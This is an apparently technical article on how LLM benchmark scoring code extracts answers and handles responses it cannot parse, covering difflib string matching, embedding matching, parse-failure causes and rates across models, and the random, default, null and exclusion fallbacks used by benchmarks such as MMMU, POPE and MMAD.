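Formatting can also make a text comparison fail. In the Qwen3-32B response that five extraction rules handled differently, the model had wrapped the option's text in a LaTeX command. Jo and colleagues warn that the leftover command could prevent a string match. Deleting punctuation doesn't fix this, because `\text{fornix}` becomes "textfornix", which matches none of the options.

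*JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, extracts answers cautiously, which avoids many of these errors. Its program applies its rules in a fixed order and takes the first result that is a valid option for that question. The rules cover plain labels, labels in brackets or boxes, circled digits, common answer phrases and the full text of an option, which the program matches to its label. They don't infer an answer from the model's medical reasoning, so a response that reaches the right diagnosis but never states an option gets no credit. This is a reasonable tradeoff if the benchmark discloses it.

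### Nearest-option matching

All of these methods can end with no answer. Nearest-option matching never does. Three of the programs that Hasan and Lwowski audited, including MMAD's and PMC-VQA's, measure the resemblance with difflib, a text-comparison module that comes with Python. Its similarity ratio is

ratio = 2M / T

where M is the number of matched characters and T is the total length of the two strings. To find M, the module looks for the longest run of characters that the strings share, then repeats the search to the left and right of that run. Identical strings score 1, and strings with no character in common score 0.

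difflib's similarity ratio is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two strings. The reply "The object is a nail." has 21 characters and the option "Yes" has 3, so the combined length is 24. The "e" and "s" match in order but the capital "Y" doesn't, which gives a ratio of 4/24, or about 0.17. For "No", the combined length is 23 and only the "o" matches, because difflib treats "N" and "n" as different characters. The ratio is 2/23, or about 0.09. "Yes" scores higher because of two letters that occur in almost any English sentence. Ending both options with a full stop raises the ratios to 0.24 and 0.17, and "Yes" still scores higher.

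According to Python's *module difflib*, Python's function for this task, `get_close_matches`, ignores any option whose ratio falls below a cutoff, which is 0.6 by default. With that cutoff, the function would return nothing for the nail, and the program could record a null value. Hasan and Lwowski found that MMAD's code, which uses the function as its fallback, sets the cutoff to zero. No ratio is lower than zero, so every reply gets an option, even an empty one. For an empty reply, both options score 0, and the function breaks the tie by choosing the string that comes later in the alphabet, "Yes".

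The method can also reverse an answer that the model did give. If the model writes "There is no defect.", the ratio is 4/22, or 0.18, for "Yes" and 2/21, or 0.10, for "No", so the program records "Yes". Converting everything to lower case first would let the "n" match and raise the ratio for "no" to 0.19. The program would then record "No", but only because of a 0.01 difference in letter overlap, which has little to do with what the model wrote.

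Restoring the default cutoff would remove most of the invented answers and some of the real ones. When a reply of L characters contains an option of n characters, the ratio is 2n/(L + n). It reaches 0.6 only if L is at most about 2.3 times n, so a reply containing "Yes" can be at most seven characters long. "Yes." passes with 0.86, but "Yes, it is." fails with 0.43. "Eyes", which isn't an answer, scores 0.57, so no cutoff can accept "Yes, it is." and reject "Eyes". The ratio is better suited to catching misspelled words, where the two strings have similar lengths, than to finding a short option in a sentence.

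### PMC-VQA's override

MMAD's program compares strings only when its parser finds no answer. PMC-VQA's program compares strings for every response and uses the result even when its parser has found a different answer.

Hasan and Lwowski measured the two effects separately on 600 questions. For Llama-3.2-11B, using the comparison only on parse failures added 2.0 points. Letting it also overwrite parsed answers subtracted 21.0, for a net loss of 19.0. On 153 questions (25.5%), the parser had extracted the correct option and the comparison replaced it with another. A 21-point loss is 126 questions, so the overwriting must also have turned about 27 wrong answers into right ones by accident.

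Pixtral-12B gained 9.7 points from the fallback and lost only 2.2 to the overwriting, probably in part because 61% of its responses failed to parse, which left few parsed answers to overwrite. Llama followed the format more often, with only 12% of its responses failing to parse, but the program lowered its score.

Comparing characters can turn a correctly extracted answer into a wrong one. Suppose the options are "Kidney", "Spleen", "Liver" and "Bladder", and the model correctly answers "B", for spleen. If the program compares that letter with the option texts, only "Bladder" contains a capital B. It scores 0.25 and the others score 0, so the program records D.

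When a reply is long, the ratio favors long options over short ones because they have more characters to match. If a 60-character reply quotes a 10-character option word for word, that option's ratio is 20/70, or 0.29. A 40-character option has a higher ratio, 40/100 or 0.40, if half of its characters happen to match something in the reply, so it is chosen instead. This affects medical options, which often vary in length, more than "Yes" and "No", which hardly do.

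Human-checked labels support the conclusion that the program under-credits Llama. Claude Opus 4.8 labeled 48 of Llama's PMC-VQA responses, after Hasan and Lwowski had tested its labels against a human reader's. Llama gave the correct option in 17 of the 48, and the program marked 15 of those 17 wrong. It also gave credit for 4 responses that didn't state the correct option. For Pixtral, it gave 5 undeserved credits and marked only 2 correct answers wrong. Of the 15 correct Llama answers marked wrong, 11 were parse failures, so the comparison also caused errors when used as a fallback. That share also shows that the sample contained far more parse failures than the benchmark as a whole, so its 31% under-credit rate is not a valid estimate for all 600 questions.

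A builder can remove the override by running the comparison only after a parse failure. Llama would then keep the 21 points, but the builder would still have to decide how to handle the remaining failures.

### Matching by meaning

*ABCD* also picks the option most similar to the reply, but it compares meanings instead of characters and changes the prompt to make that easier. Nowak, Cadet and Chin replace the letters in front of the options with identical dashes. They ask the model to finish with "the answer is" and the full text of its chosen option, copied exactly and without a letter. A small model then turns the extracted answer and each option into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The program records the option whose embedding points in the direction closest to that of the answer's embedding, as measured by cosine similarity. "Dry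 and scorched" could match "arid and parched", even though they share only the word "and".

Replacing the option letters with dashes and asking for the full text of the answer is meant to stop models from using the letters as a shortcut. To demonstrate the shortcut, Nowak, Cadet and Chin wrote 1,000 questions out of random words, each with four options and a randomly chosen "correct" answer. They put five solved examples in the prompt and moved the correct answers in the examples and the test questions to the same position. A model that didn't use this pattern should score 25%. With letters, gpt-oss-20b averaged 95.4%, and its reasoning explicitly mentioned the answers in the examples. With dashes and full text, it averaged 54.0%, still well above chance.

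On real benchmarks, they ran 13 models with the options in their original order and then with the correct answer moved to each position in turn. Across five benchmarks, the variance of a model's accuracy over these runs fell to about a third of its value under the letter format, but the reduction differed widely between benchmarks. The ratio of the new variance to the old was 0.11 on CommonsenseQA, 0.23 on INCLUDE (exam questions in several languages), 0.33 on ARC (school science) and 0.49 on GPQA (graduate-level science). On MMLU-Pro it was 0.99, so the variance barely changed for the typical model.

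These tests favor the new format somewhat, because on every benchmark except GPQA the correct answers in the solved examples were moved along with the test answers. A model could then copy the position it saw in the examples, which makes scores under the letter format vary more than they would in an ordinary evaluation. On GPQA the examples did not change and the variance still fell by about half, which is probably a better guide to what an evaluator would gain.

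The extra computing added about 3% to the run time in a test with Gemma-3-12B on CommonsenseQA, which took 37.4 seconds instead of 36.3. On MMLU-Pro in its original order, 12 of the 13 models scored lower than with letters, and the average fall was about 2.5 points. Nemotron-3-Nano fell from 61.6 to 53.3. On CommonsenseQA, the average rose by about half a point. The lower scores could mean that models lost an unfair advantage, that they found the format harder, or that the program matched some answers to the wrong option. Without human labels for the responses, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

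The stability may not come from the embeddings, because the new format changes the labels, the instructions and the matching method together, and swapping in other embedding models or similarity measures made little difference. Since the prompt asks for an exact copy of the option, plain text matching might do nearly as well. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) found something similar for questionnaires in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*. On three datasets, simple rules that match option texts beat the best of the small neural models trained to sort replies into options.

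Matching by meaning has the same weakness as a zero cutoff. *ABCD* picks the most similar option, however low the similarity. Given "The object is a nail." and the options "Yes" and "No", it would also have recorded one of them. When its other patterns fail, it uses the last sentence of the response as the answer, as it did for 17% of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's responses on MMLU-Pro. Only one response in all the MMLU-Pro runs ended without an option to compare, so the parse-failure rate was practically zero for every model, even though some of those last sentences may not have contained an answer.

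## Which responses fail to parse, and why

The parse-failure rate counts responses that contain an answer the extraction pattern missed, such as a single letter in bold, together with responses that contain no answer, such as a description of the picture and nothing else. A slightly better pattern would recover only the first kind. Evaluators have to read a sample of the failures and sort it by cause to find out which ones they can fix.

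The table lists six common causes. The last example is a real reply from Pixtral, and the others are invented.

| Cause | Example | Can a better parser recover the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected format | The letter D in bold, when the parser looks for "D." or "D)" | Yes |
| Answer in words | "The spleen.", when the parser looks for a letter | Usually, by matching option texts |
| Reasoning cut off by the token limit | "Option B ignores friction, so we still need to" | No |
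| Refusal or hedge | "I can't interpret medical scans." | No |
| Contradictory answers | "Both A and C are correct." | Only if the model clearly corrects itself |
| No commitment | "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." | No |

Pixtral wrote that last reply on MMAD, the factory-inspection benchmark, whose prompt ends "Answer with the option's letter from the given choices directly." Despite this explicit instruction, Pixtral gave no letter on 489 of the 1,670 questions (29%). The compression that let the models fit on one graphics card doesn't seem to be the cause. When Hasan and Lwowski repeated the test with eight bits per weight instead of four, the models followed the format no better.

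### What a better parser can recover

Unexpected formats are the easiest failures to fix. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) collected 345,600 responses from ten open models to MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU. The prompt asked for an option letter followed by a short justification. Two patterns that match a letter next to a punctuation mark found an option in 94.1% of the responses. A third rule, which accepts a letter alone on the first line, with or without Markdown emphasis, found one in another 4.3%. That left 5,237 responses (1.5%) without an option.

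One extra rule therefore removed about three-quarters of the failures. It also seems to have been accurate, since it agreed with human reviewers on all 14 recovered answers in their sample. But 14 is a small number, and Yeom and colleagues settled the rules after the reviewers had finished, so this wasn't an independent test.

Answers in words are harder to parse because the parser has to match them to option texts, which can introduce errors. They can also make up a small part of the failures. Hasan and Lwowski's readers labelled 110 MMAD parse failures and found that the model had committed to an option in only 23% of them. In 17% of the 110, it had stated the correct answer in words, for example by writing "No." In the 77% where the model hadn't committed to an option, even a perfect parser would have found no answer.

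By contrast, about nine in ten of Llama's failures on ScienceQA contained a bracketed answer that a corrected pattern could read. The same high failure rate can therefore come from code that needs a small correction or from models that don't answer the question.

A parser can't recover an answer from a refusal, but it can record that the model refused, which is useful because a different prompt may help. The audit has no separate count of refusals, because its "none" label also covers responses in which the model hedged, described the image or ran out of tokens. One label is enough to decide whether the model earned the point, but an evaluator trying to lower the failure rate would want separate labels.

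Hedged responses need some care because some still choose an option ("I'm not certain, but B") and others don't ("It could be A or B"). The audit's human and model labels differed on three MMAD responses, all borderline: a hedge, a contradictory reply and an answer buried in other text.

Contradictory replies often don't appear among the parse failures. For example, a pattern that takes the last standalone letter extracts C from "Both A and C are correct", and the reply counts as parsed. An evaluator who reads only the failures will miss these replies, so a parser should check for more than one stated answer before it chooses a letter.

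### Responses that run out of tokens

Evaluators set a maximum number of tokens for each response, partly to control costs. A model that reaches the limit stops, often before stating its answer. The software that runs a model normally reports whether a response ended on its own or hit the limit, so a scoring program can log this cause without interpreting any text.

Raising the token limit doesn't always prevent most parsing failures. Hasan and Lwowski allowed 16 tokens per response on MMAD, then repeated the test with 64. Pixtral's failure rate fell from 29% to 27%, and Llama's from 37% to 33%. Most of the failures remained because the models were describing the image or answering in words. The longer limit also reduced the gain from nearest-option matching, from 21.2 to 18.3 points for Pixtral and from 22.0 to 17.1 for Llama.

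A token limit alone can cause parse failures when a model reasons before it answers. Yeom and colleagues allowed 256 tokens, which is enough for a letter and a short justification. But Qwen3-8B reasons at length by default, and two-thirds of its responses were cut off before it finished reasoning. They switched the reasoning off and generated its responses again. Otherwise, they would have been comparing the other nine models' answers with Qwen3-8B's incomplete reasoning.

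Even much higher token limits cut some responses short. Jo and colleagues allowed 4,096 tokens on MMLU, and between 2.8% and 6.8% of each model's responses did not reach the end of the reasoning. They then applied the extraction rule that had worked best for each model to these unfinished responses. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last three rows cover only the unfinished responses.

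| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished responses | 2.8 | 2.9 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Extraction rule | answer-is-correct | answer-is-correct | last-extract | flexible-extract | answer-is-correct |
| Correct option found | 37.1 | 33.8 | 42.1 | 26.6 | 25.5 |
| Wrong option found | 32.2 | 22.6 | 53.6 | 65.7 | 19.2 |
| No option found | 30.7 | 43.6 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 55.3 |

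The two rules that accept a letter without any announcement, last-extract and flexible-extract, rarely produced a parse failure. For R1-Llama-8B, flexible-extract found a letter in about 92% of the unfinished responses, but only 29% of those letters were correct, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The answer-is-correct rule found fewer options, and 54% to 60% of them were correct, though the rules ran on different models, so these percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, a low parse-failure rate on unfinished responses doesn't mean the extracted letters are reliable, since the parser may be picking up an option mentioned partway through the reasoning.

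A higher token limit wouldn't necessarily fix these responses. Jo and colleagues found that most of them were unfinished because the model had started repeating itself, and a model stuck in a loop can fill 8,000 tokens as easily as 4,000. A reasonable check is to rerun only the unfinished responses with a higher limit and count how many reach an answer.

### Failure rates by model and task

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of failure rates. It tested 36 open models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, six of them multiple-choice. The prompt let each model reason first but told it to end with "Final answer: X", and responses were limited to 2,048 tokens. A response counted as a parse failure if a regular expression couldn't find the "Final answer" line. The table shows the percentage of responses that failed to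 parse for eight of the models on four benchmarks. ARC-Easy is the easier part of ARC, the school-science test.

| Model | ARC-Easy | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.3 | 2.6 | 16.1 | 25.2 |
| Llama-3 3B | 5.2 | 21.8 | 47.4 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3 1B | 3.6 | 9.0 | 26.0 | 36.4 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.0 | 1.6 | 17.4 | 51.1 |
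| EuroLLM 1.7B | 98.7 | 94.1 | 69.9 | 83.0 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Larger models tend to fail less often, but size is a poor predictor of any particular model's failure rate. Llama-3 3B fails more often than the 1B version on three of these four benchmarks, and Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model in the table, hardly ever fails.

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues don't separate the failures by cause, but the differences between benchmarks suggest some. OLMo-3 32B wrote the requested "Final answer:" line on nearly every ARC-Easy question, so it can follow the format. It failed on half of the GPQA questions, which are much harder and invite longer reasoning, so it probably ran out of tokens. EuroLLM 1.7B failed most often on ARC-Easy, where answers need the least reasoning. It probably doesn't write "Final answer:", and a parser that accepted other wordings might recover many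 of its answers.

Parse failure rates differ between models, so how a program scores failures can bias a comparison between them. On MMLU-Pro, 47.4% of Llama-3 3B's responses fail to parse, compared with 1.3% of Gemma-3 27B's.

The 13 models in *ABCD* differ in a similar way on MMLU-Pro. Without the two loosest steps in the paper's parser, the failure rate would have been 0.2% for Nemotron-Cascade-8B, 1.4% for Qwen3-8B, 4.8% for gpt-oss-20b, 13.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 25.3% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B are the same size, so size can't explain the difference between them, which most likely comes from their training. The rates could be different with a prompt that asks for a letter instead of an option's full text.

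A model's failure rate on one benchmark is also a poor predictor of its rate on another. In Hasan and Lwowski's audit, Gemma-4-E4B had no failures on MMAD but a 27% failure rate on the university-level benchmark MMMU, the highest of the five models. Pixtral failed on 61% of the medical questions in PMC-VQA and 4% of the mathematics questions in MathVista. On MathVision, another mathematics benchmark, every model failed on more than half of the questions.

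Parse failure rates can differ widely even between two benchmarks with yes-or-no questions. Llama's responses failed to parse on 37% of MMAD questions and 0.3% of POPE questions, which ask whether an object is in a picture. POPE's answers are the words "yes" and "no", while MMAD requires the letter that stands for one of them, and this may explain much of the gap.

### Parsing errors and matching errors

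Some of the responses that fail to parse would have been wrong anyway, so the failure rate alone doesn't show how much the failures lower a score. To estimate this effect, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, compare every response with the reference answer and label it correct or incorrect. Human annotators agreed with 97.5% of the labels in a sample of 3,212.

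They then compared each model's accuracy under the regular expression with its accuracy according to the labels. They divided the difference into parse failures and matching errors, where the program extracted some text but marked it differently from the label. The table gives averages over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, in percentage points, and the change in each model's rank among all 36.

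| Model | Total change in score | From parse failures | From matching | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.5 | up 6.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | up 4.7 |
| Llama-3 3B | −13.1 | −8.5 | −4.6 | down 0.5 |
| Llama-3 8B | −23.3 | −0.9 | −22.3 | down 6.4 |
| Qwen-3 4B | −3.2 | −0.5 | −2.7 | up 3.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 | down 17.6 |

Parse failures cause most of Llama-3 3B's loss, but matching errors cause far more of the loss than parse failures do for Llama-3 8B and Qwen-3 32B. On MMLU-Pro, only 4.3% of Qwen-3 32B's replies failed to parse, but the model still lost 37.7 points, 36.4 of them to matching errors. The pattern keeps whatever follows "Final answer:" on the line, so a reply such as "Final answer: C) Spleen" fails the exact match with the key "C". Replies like this probably account for many of Qwen-3 32B's lost points.

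*BERT-as-a-Judge* includes a similar example from a mathematics test. Falcon-3 7B wrote the correct answer, 45, after "Final answer:" but put it in a LaTeX box, and the program marked it wrong.

The changes in rank are large because some models lost many more points than others. Gemma-3 4B rose about six places because other models lost points. Its own score rose by only 0.3 points, which is too small to be meaningful given that human annotators disagreed with 2.5% of the labels. Qwen-3 32B fell almost 18 places, which is far too many for labeling errors to explain.

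Parse failures can also change how models rank. OLMo-3 32B lost 25.9 points on GPQA, 22.3 of them to parse failures, and fell 11 places. On MMLU-Pro, parse failures lowered Llama-3 3B's score by 14.0 points and Gemma-3 27B's by only 0.4, so marking every parse failure wrong widened the gap between those two models by 13.6 points.

Dividing the points lost by the failure rate gives the share of failed responses that contained a correct answer. That share is about 30% (14.0/47.4) for Llama-3 3B on MMLU-Pro and about 44% (22.3/51.1) for OLMo-3 32B on GPQA.

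The program couldn't parse 92.1% of Llama-3 70B's responses on MATH, a set of competition problems that ask for a written answer instead of an option. Marking those responses wrong lowered the model's score by 71.5 points, so about 78% of them were correct. This rule lowers the score of a capable model with an unusual format much more than that of a model that was mostly wrong anyway.

### Failure rates by language

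In Yeom and colleagues' data, language had little effect on how often responses contained no option. They used questions in English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. When they grouped the responses by the language of the question, the share without an option was lowest at 0.9% and highest at 2.3%. Grouped by the language they asked the model to answer in, it stayed between 1.1% and 2.1%. The highest rate for any single model was 4.2%. The differences between languages are too small to affect a comparison between them much.

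The test was easy for a parser, though, because the option letters were the same in all six languages, the models had to put the letter first, and the patterns didn't depend on any English words. A parser that searches for "answer is" would probably fail much more often on responses in Hindi or Korean. Matching option texts would also be risky, because models don't always answer in the requested language. In a sample from MMMLU and two other question sets, human reviewers found that only 61.4% of the responses did.

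Comparing parse-failure rates across languages is even harder when the rates come from separate benchmarks, because the questions differ too. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) classified 76.1% of the questions in KMMLU, a Korean counterpart to MMLU, as science, technology, engineering or mathematics. More than half of the English MMLU is humanities and social science. If technical questions lead to longer reasoning and more unfinished responses, a model's responses could fail to parse more often on KMMLU even if the model handled Korean and English equally well.

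Yeom and colleagues avoided this problem by asking the same 960 MMMLU questions in every language, but translation introduced other problems. Reviewers found major defects in 38 of the 144 question versions they checked, and in 23 of those the options no longer matched the originals. If a model's correct answer isn't among the options, it may reasonably choose none of them, and the parser would count that response as a failure.

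## Choosing what to record when no answer is found

Even a well-written parser fails to find an option in some responses, so the scoring program needs a fallback rule for what to record. Hasan and Lwowski read the released code of the eight benchmarks in their audit and found four kinds of fallback. The table lists them, along with the fallback used by MMLU-Pro, which wasn't in the audit.

| What the program records | Benchmarks | When the response earns the point |
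|---|---|---|
| An option picked at random | MMMU, ScienceQA, MMLU-Pro | When the pick happens to match the answer key |
| The option with the most similar text | MMAD, OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA, MathVista | When that option happens to be the answer key |
| A fixed label, "yes" | POPE | Whenever the answer key is "yes" |
| A null value | MathVision | Never |

MathVista compares texts only after a second model has tried to extract the answer, so few of its responses reach this step. The first three fallbacks can all award a point for a response that contains no answer. None of the eight papers reports how much of its scores came from the fallback. Some programs outside the audit exclude responses when no answer is found, and a few stop with an error.

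### The reasons for picking at random

*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) uses "random selection" as a "remedy" when a multiple-choice response contains no valid answer. On open questions, which ask for a number or a short phrase, the scoring program marks such a response wrong. A refusal therefore scores zero on an open question but an average of a quarter of a point on a multiple-choice question with four options. Multiple-choice questions make up 94% of the benchmark's 11,550 questions, so the random-selection rule covers nearly all of it.

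For MMLU-Pro, Wang and colleagues explain that a random option ensures "consistent answer provision across all evaluations". This rule does give every response an option, but a null value is just as consistent, because a program can mark a response wrong without a letter to compare.

A better argument for the random pick is that it scores unreadable responses at chance level. Yue and colleagues calculated that choosing at random on every question would score 23.9% on MMMU's test set. A model whose responses never parse would score close to that with a random fallback but zero with a null value, which would make it look worse than guessing. The random fallback makes the bottom of the scale easier to interpret, but a score near 24% could then come from a model that answered no better than chance or from one that gave no readable answers.

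Random picks also affect any analysis based on the marks. Yue and colleagues sampled 150 responses from OpenAI's GPT-4V that the program had marked wrong. They classified 3% as refusals and 1% as failures to extract the answer. The sample excluded any refusal whose random pick matched the answer key, so refusals were probably a little more common than 3% suggests.

### MMMU's parser, step by step

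How often MMMU's program picks at random depends on the steps before it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ESC*, describe those steps, and InfoChartQA's *compare_multiple.py*, the scoring code for a benchmark of questions about charts, contains a modified version of the same function. The function removes punctuation from the ends of the response and adds a space at each end. It then tries four steps in order and stops at the first one that produces an option:

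1. Look for each option letter in brackets, such as "(B)".
2. Look for each option letter with a space on both sides.
3. If the response has more than five words, look for the text of each option, ignoring case.
4. Pick an option at random.

If one of the first three steps finds several options, the function keeps the one that appears last in the response.

The invented replies below respond to a question about a building's style. The options are (A) Baroque, (B) Gothic, (C) Rococo and (D) Neoclassical.

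| Reply | Step that decides | Recorded option |
|---|---|---|
| (B) | 1 | B |
| B. | 2 | B |
| The style of this building is Gothic. | 3 | B |
| It isn't (A) or (C), so B. | 1 | C |
| B. Gothic | 4 | a random option |
| Gothic. | 4 | a random option |
| It must be B, given the pointed arches. | 4 | a random option |

All seven replies give Gothic as the answer, but three of them go to the random step. In "B. Gothic", step 2 fails because the B is followed by a full stop instead of a space, and the reply is too short for step 3. The length limit therefore excludes the replies in which an option's text is likely to be the whole answer. If Gothic is correct, a random pick will be wrong three times out of four for these replies, so a random fallback can give a model too little credit as well as too much.

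The function extracts the wrong answer from the fourth reply for a different reason. Step 1 finds A and C in brackets, so the function never looks for the unbracketed B. It records C, the later of the two, and the reply counts as parsed.

InfoChartQA's version still has a "randomly choose one" comment, but the code below it records the word "None" followed by a random number from 0 to 255. This can't match any option letter, so the program marks the reply wrong. The number is probably there to prevent a false match. InfoChartQA runs the same function on the reply and the answer key, and if both failed to parse, two plain "None" values would count as equal. With the random numbers attached, the chance of a match in such cases is 1 in 256.

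### How the random pick spread

Developers of evaluation toolkits have adapted benchmark code for their own use, and the random pick has often come with it. One such toolkit is VLMEvalKit, which scores vision-language models and produces the results for a public ranking called the OpenVLM leaderboard. VLMEvalKit's *cmmmu.py*, in a copy hosted on Hugging Face, scores CMMMU, a Chinese counterpart to MMMU. Its multiple-choice function follows the same order as MMMU's: bracketed letters, bare letters, option text, random choice. The last step reads:

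```
return random.choice(all_choices)
# return ''
```

Python ignores everything after a `#`, so the second line does nothing. If the first line were deleted and the `#` removed, the function would return an empty answer, which the program would mark wrong. Someone seems to have considered that rule, or used it for a time, before settling on the random pick.

Other parts of the function differ from MMMU's. The second step counts letters even without spaces around them, so the word "DNA" counts once for A and once for D. The function returns the option with the highest count and joins any ties, so "DNA" gives "AD". Joining ties makes sense because, according to the prompt, some questions have more than one correct option. But the random step always returns a single letter, so its answer never gets the point on a question with two correct options.

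CMMMU's true-or-false questions have a random fallback too. The program counts the parts of the reply that contain words for "correct" and the parts that contain words for "wrong", and picks an answer at random if the counts are equal, including when both are zero. A reply with no answer therefore has a 50% chance of earning the point.

The rest of VLMEvalKit has two fallbacks. According to its *Quickstart*, the toolkit uses a language model to extract answers if the user has supplied an access key for one, and otherwise searches for "Yes", "No" or an option letter. Hasan and Lwowski found that the toolkit picks an answer at random if the language model's attempts fail, but records a fixed placeholder if it is using only the text search and finds nothing. Two people could run the toolkit on the same responses and get different fallbacks because only one had set up a key.

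When *string utils*, a file from a toolkit for Huawei's Ascend chips, finds no answer in a model's response, it records the letter Z as a placeholder, along with a message about the failure. No question has an option Z, so the program marks the response wrong, and an evaluator can count the Zs afterwards. However, a reader who doesn't know the convention might mistake Z for the model's choice.

At least two fallbacks are in use for ScienceQA. The official code picks an option at random. *eval science qa*, another scoring script for the benchmark, handles a response it can't parse by returning −1, which never matches the answer key. The random pick is still on the next line, but it never runs because the function has already returned. The script also saves "FAILED" as the extracted answer, which makes the failures easy to count. It saves the same label if a model writes "The answer is" with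 a letter twice, even if the second is clearly a correction.

A user may not learn any of this from a toolkit's documentation. Intel's *utils.eval_utils* lists a function with the same name as the one in InfoChartQA's code, described only as parsing the prediction from the response. The multimodal toolkit FlagEvalMM adapts MMMU's official code with changes "to improve robustness", but its description doesn't include whether the random pick was changed. To find out, a user has to read the function that handles multiple-choice questions.

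Following each benchmark's official rule can also put several fallbacks into one results table. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether an emotional message, such as one expressing sadness, leads a vision-language model to correct its mistakes. For MMMU, they kept the official rule of picking a random option when no answer is found, and fixed the seed. For AI2D, a set of questions about school-science diagrams, they marked every parse failure wrong. They state both rules in the appendix, so readers can account for the difference.

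This choice affects how far each result can be trusted. On MMMU, the method raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 34.66% to 34.77%, a gain of one question out of 857, which one lucky random pick could produce. On AI2D, the same model gained 2.49 points, or about 77 questions, and random picks can't have contributed. Some of that gain could still come from replies that became readable on the second attempt rather than from better answers.

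### What a default label does

POPE's official code records "yes" when it finds no answer. This default is simpler than a random pick and gives the same result every time, but it favors one answer. The correct answer is "yes" for half of POPE's questions, so a model whose replies never parse would score 50% accuracy whether the default were "yes" or "no".

POPE's other main metric, F1, does depend on which label the program records. F1 measures how well a model identifies the "yes" cases:

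F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of correct "yes" answers, FP the number of incorrect "yes" answers, and FN the number of "yes" questions that the model got wrong. If a model answers none of 3,000 questions, a default of "yes" gives 1,500 correct and 1,500 incorrect "yes" answers, so F1 is 3,000/4,500, or 0.67. A default of "no" gives no correct "yes" answers, so F1 is zero.

Nguyen and colleagues changed this fallback and labeled unmatched replies "unknown". Before their correction method was applied, Qwen2-VL-7B had an accuracy of about 50.8% on all three parts of POPE and an F1 of only 3.4%. These figures are consistent with almost every reply being scored as "no". Either the model answered "no" nearly every time, or the calculation grouped "unknown" with "no". Counting the "unknown" replies would show which. Accuracy rose by about 30 points with the correction method,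 and that gain would mean something very different under each explanation.

### Marking failures wrong or leaving them out

A response recorded as null still counts as a question but scores zero. *JMed48k* treats refusals and unreadable answers this way because a licensing exam tests whether answers are correct, not whether a candidate is wise to decline. The rule also keeps the number of scored questions the same for every model.

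*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) studies how to choose among several language models for each question. It counts parse failures as incorrect because dropping them would silently reduce the number of questions a model is scored on. It scores multiple-choice questions by likelihood, so this rule applies mainly to written answers.

*PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning test with true-or-false and whole-number answers, also counts parse failures as incorrect. It releases every raw response and extracted answer, with a flag on each parse failure, so readers can recalculate the scores under a different rule.

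Other researchers exclude these failures from the score. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) asked models to rate how much responsibility or blame a person deserves on a four-step scale from "no" to "high", and calculated accuracy from the valid answers only. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests knowledge needed for teaching children to read, sends unreadable answers to a second model and excludes any that still can't be resolved instead of counting them as wrong.

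Exclusion makes most sense when a benchmark is meant to diagnose why a model fails. *AusClinBench* (2026) asks each question about Australian clinical policy twice, first without the relevant rule and then with it. If the model is wrong the first time and right the second, the benchmark classifies the item as a recall failure, meaning that the model didn't produce the current rule unaided. Marking a correct but unreadable first reply wrong would turn a formatting problem into evidence of a recall failure, so *AusClinBench* drops the pair from this analysis if either answer is missing. It reports parse failures separately, along with the effect of marking them wrong.

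Dropping whole pairs or groups can remove a larger share of the data than the failure rate. If 5% of replies in each half of a paired test fail independently, about 10% of the pairs are missing at least one valid reply. Yu and colleagues have a similar problem when they compare how models and humans rank the people in a story. One invalid answer removes the whole story, so stories with more people are more likely to be excluded.

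The two medical benchmarks also differ in how they score calls that return nothing, for example because of a server fault. JMed48k marks them wrong, while AusClinBench excludes them and lists them separately from parse failures. A fault in the provider's server isn't an answer from the model, so excluding the call seems fairer, and repeating it would be better still. But AusClinBench also excludes calls that exceed a time limit. A model that gets stuck repeating itself could reach that limit, and excluding those calls would hide that weakness.

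For accuracy, the two rules are easy to convert. If a share f of the responses fails to parse and the score with a null value is a, the score with exclusion is

a / (1 − f)

Both scores have the same number of correct answers in the numerator, but the second has fewer questions in the denominator, so it can never be lower than the first. The gap between them grows with the failure rate.

When a scorer stops with an error, as *eval_multi_choice* does, someone still has to decide what to record for that question. A model that fails to give a readable answer on 1% of questions will trigger about ten errors per thousand questions. If the surrounding software catches these errors and averages the remaining marks, it excludes the failed questions from the score without anyone having decided to exclude them.

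### How much the fallback adds

The table shows how many percentage points each benchmark's own fallback added to scores in Hasan and Lwowski's audit, compared with recording a null value. Parse-failure rates are in brackets.

| Benchmark | Gemma | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 | Pixtral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAD | 0.0 (0%) | 0.0 (0%) | 0.0 (0%) | +21.2 (29%) | +22.0 (37%) |
| MMMU | +4.0 (27%) | +0.7 (4%) | +4.7 (17%) | +2.7 (16%) | +8.7 (21%) |
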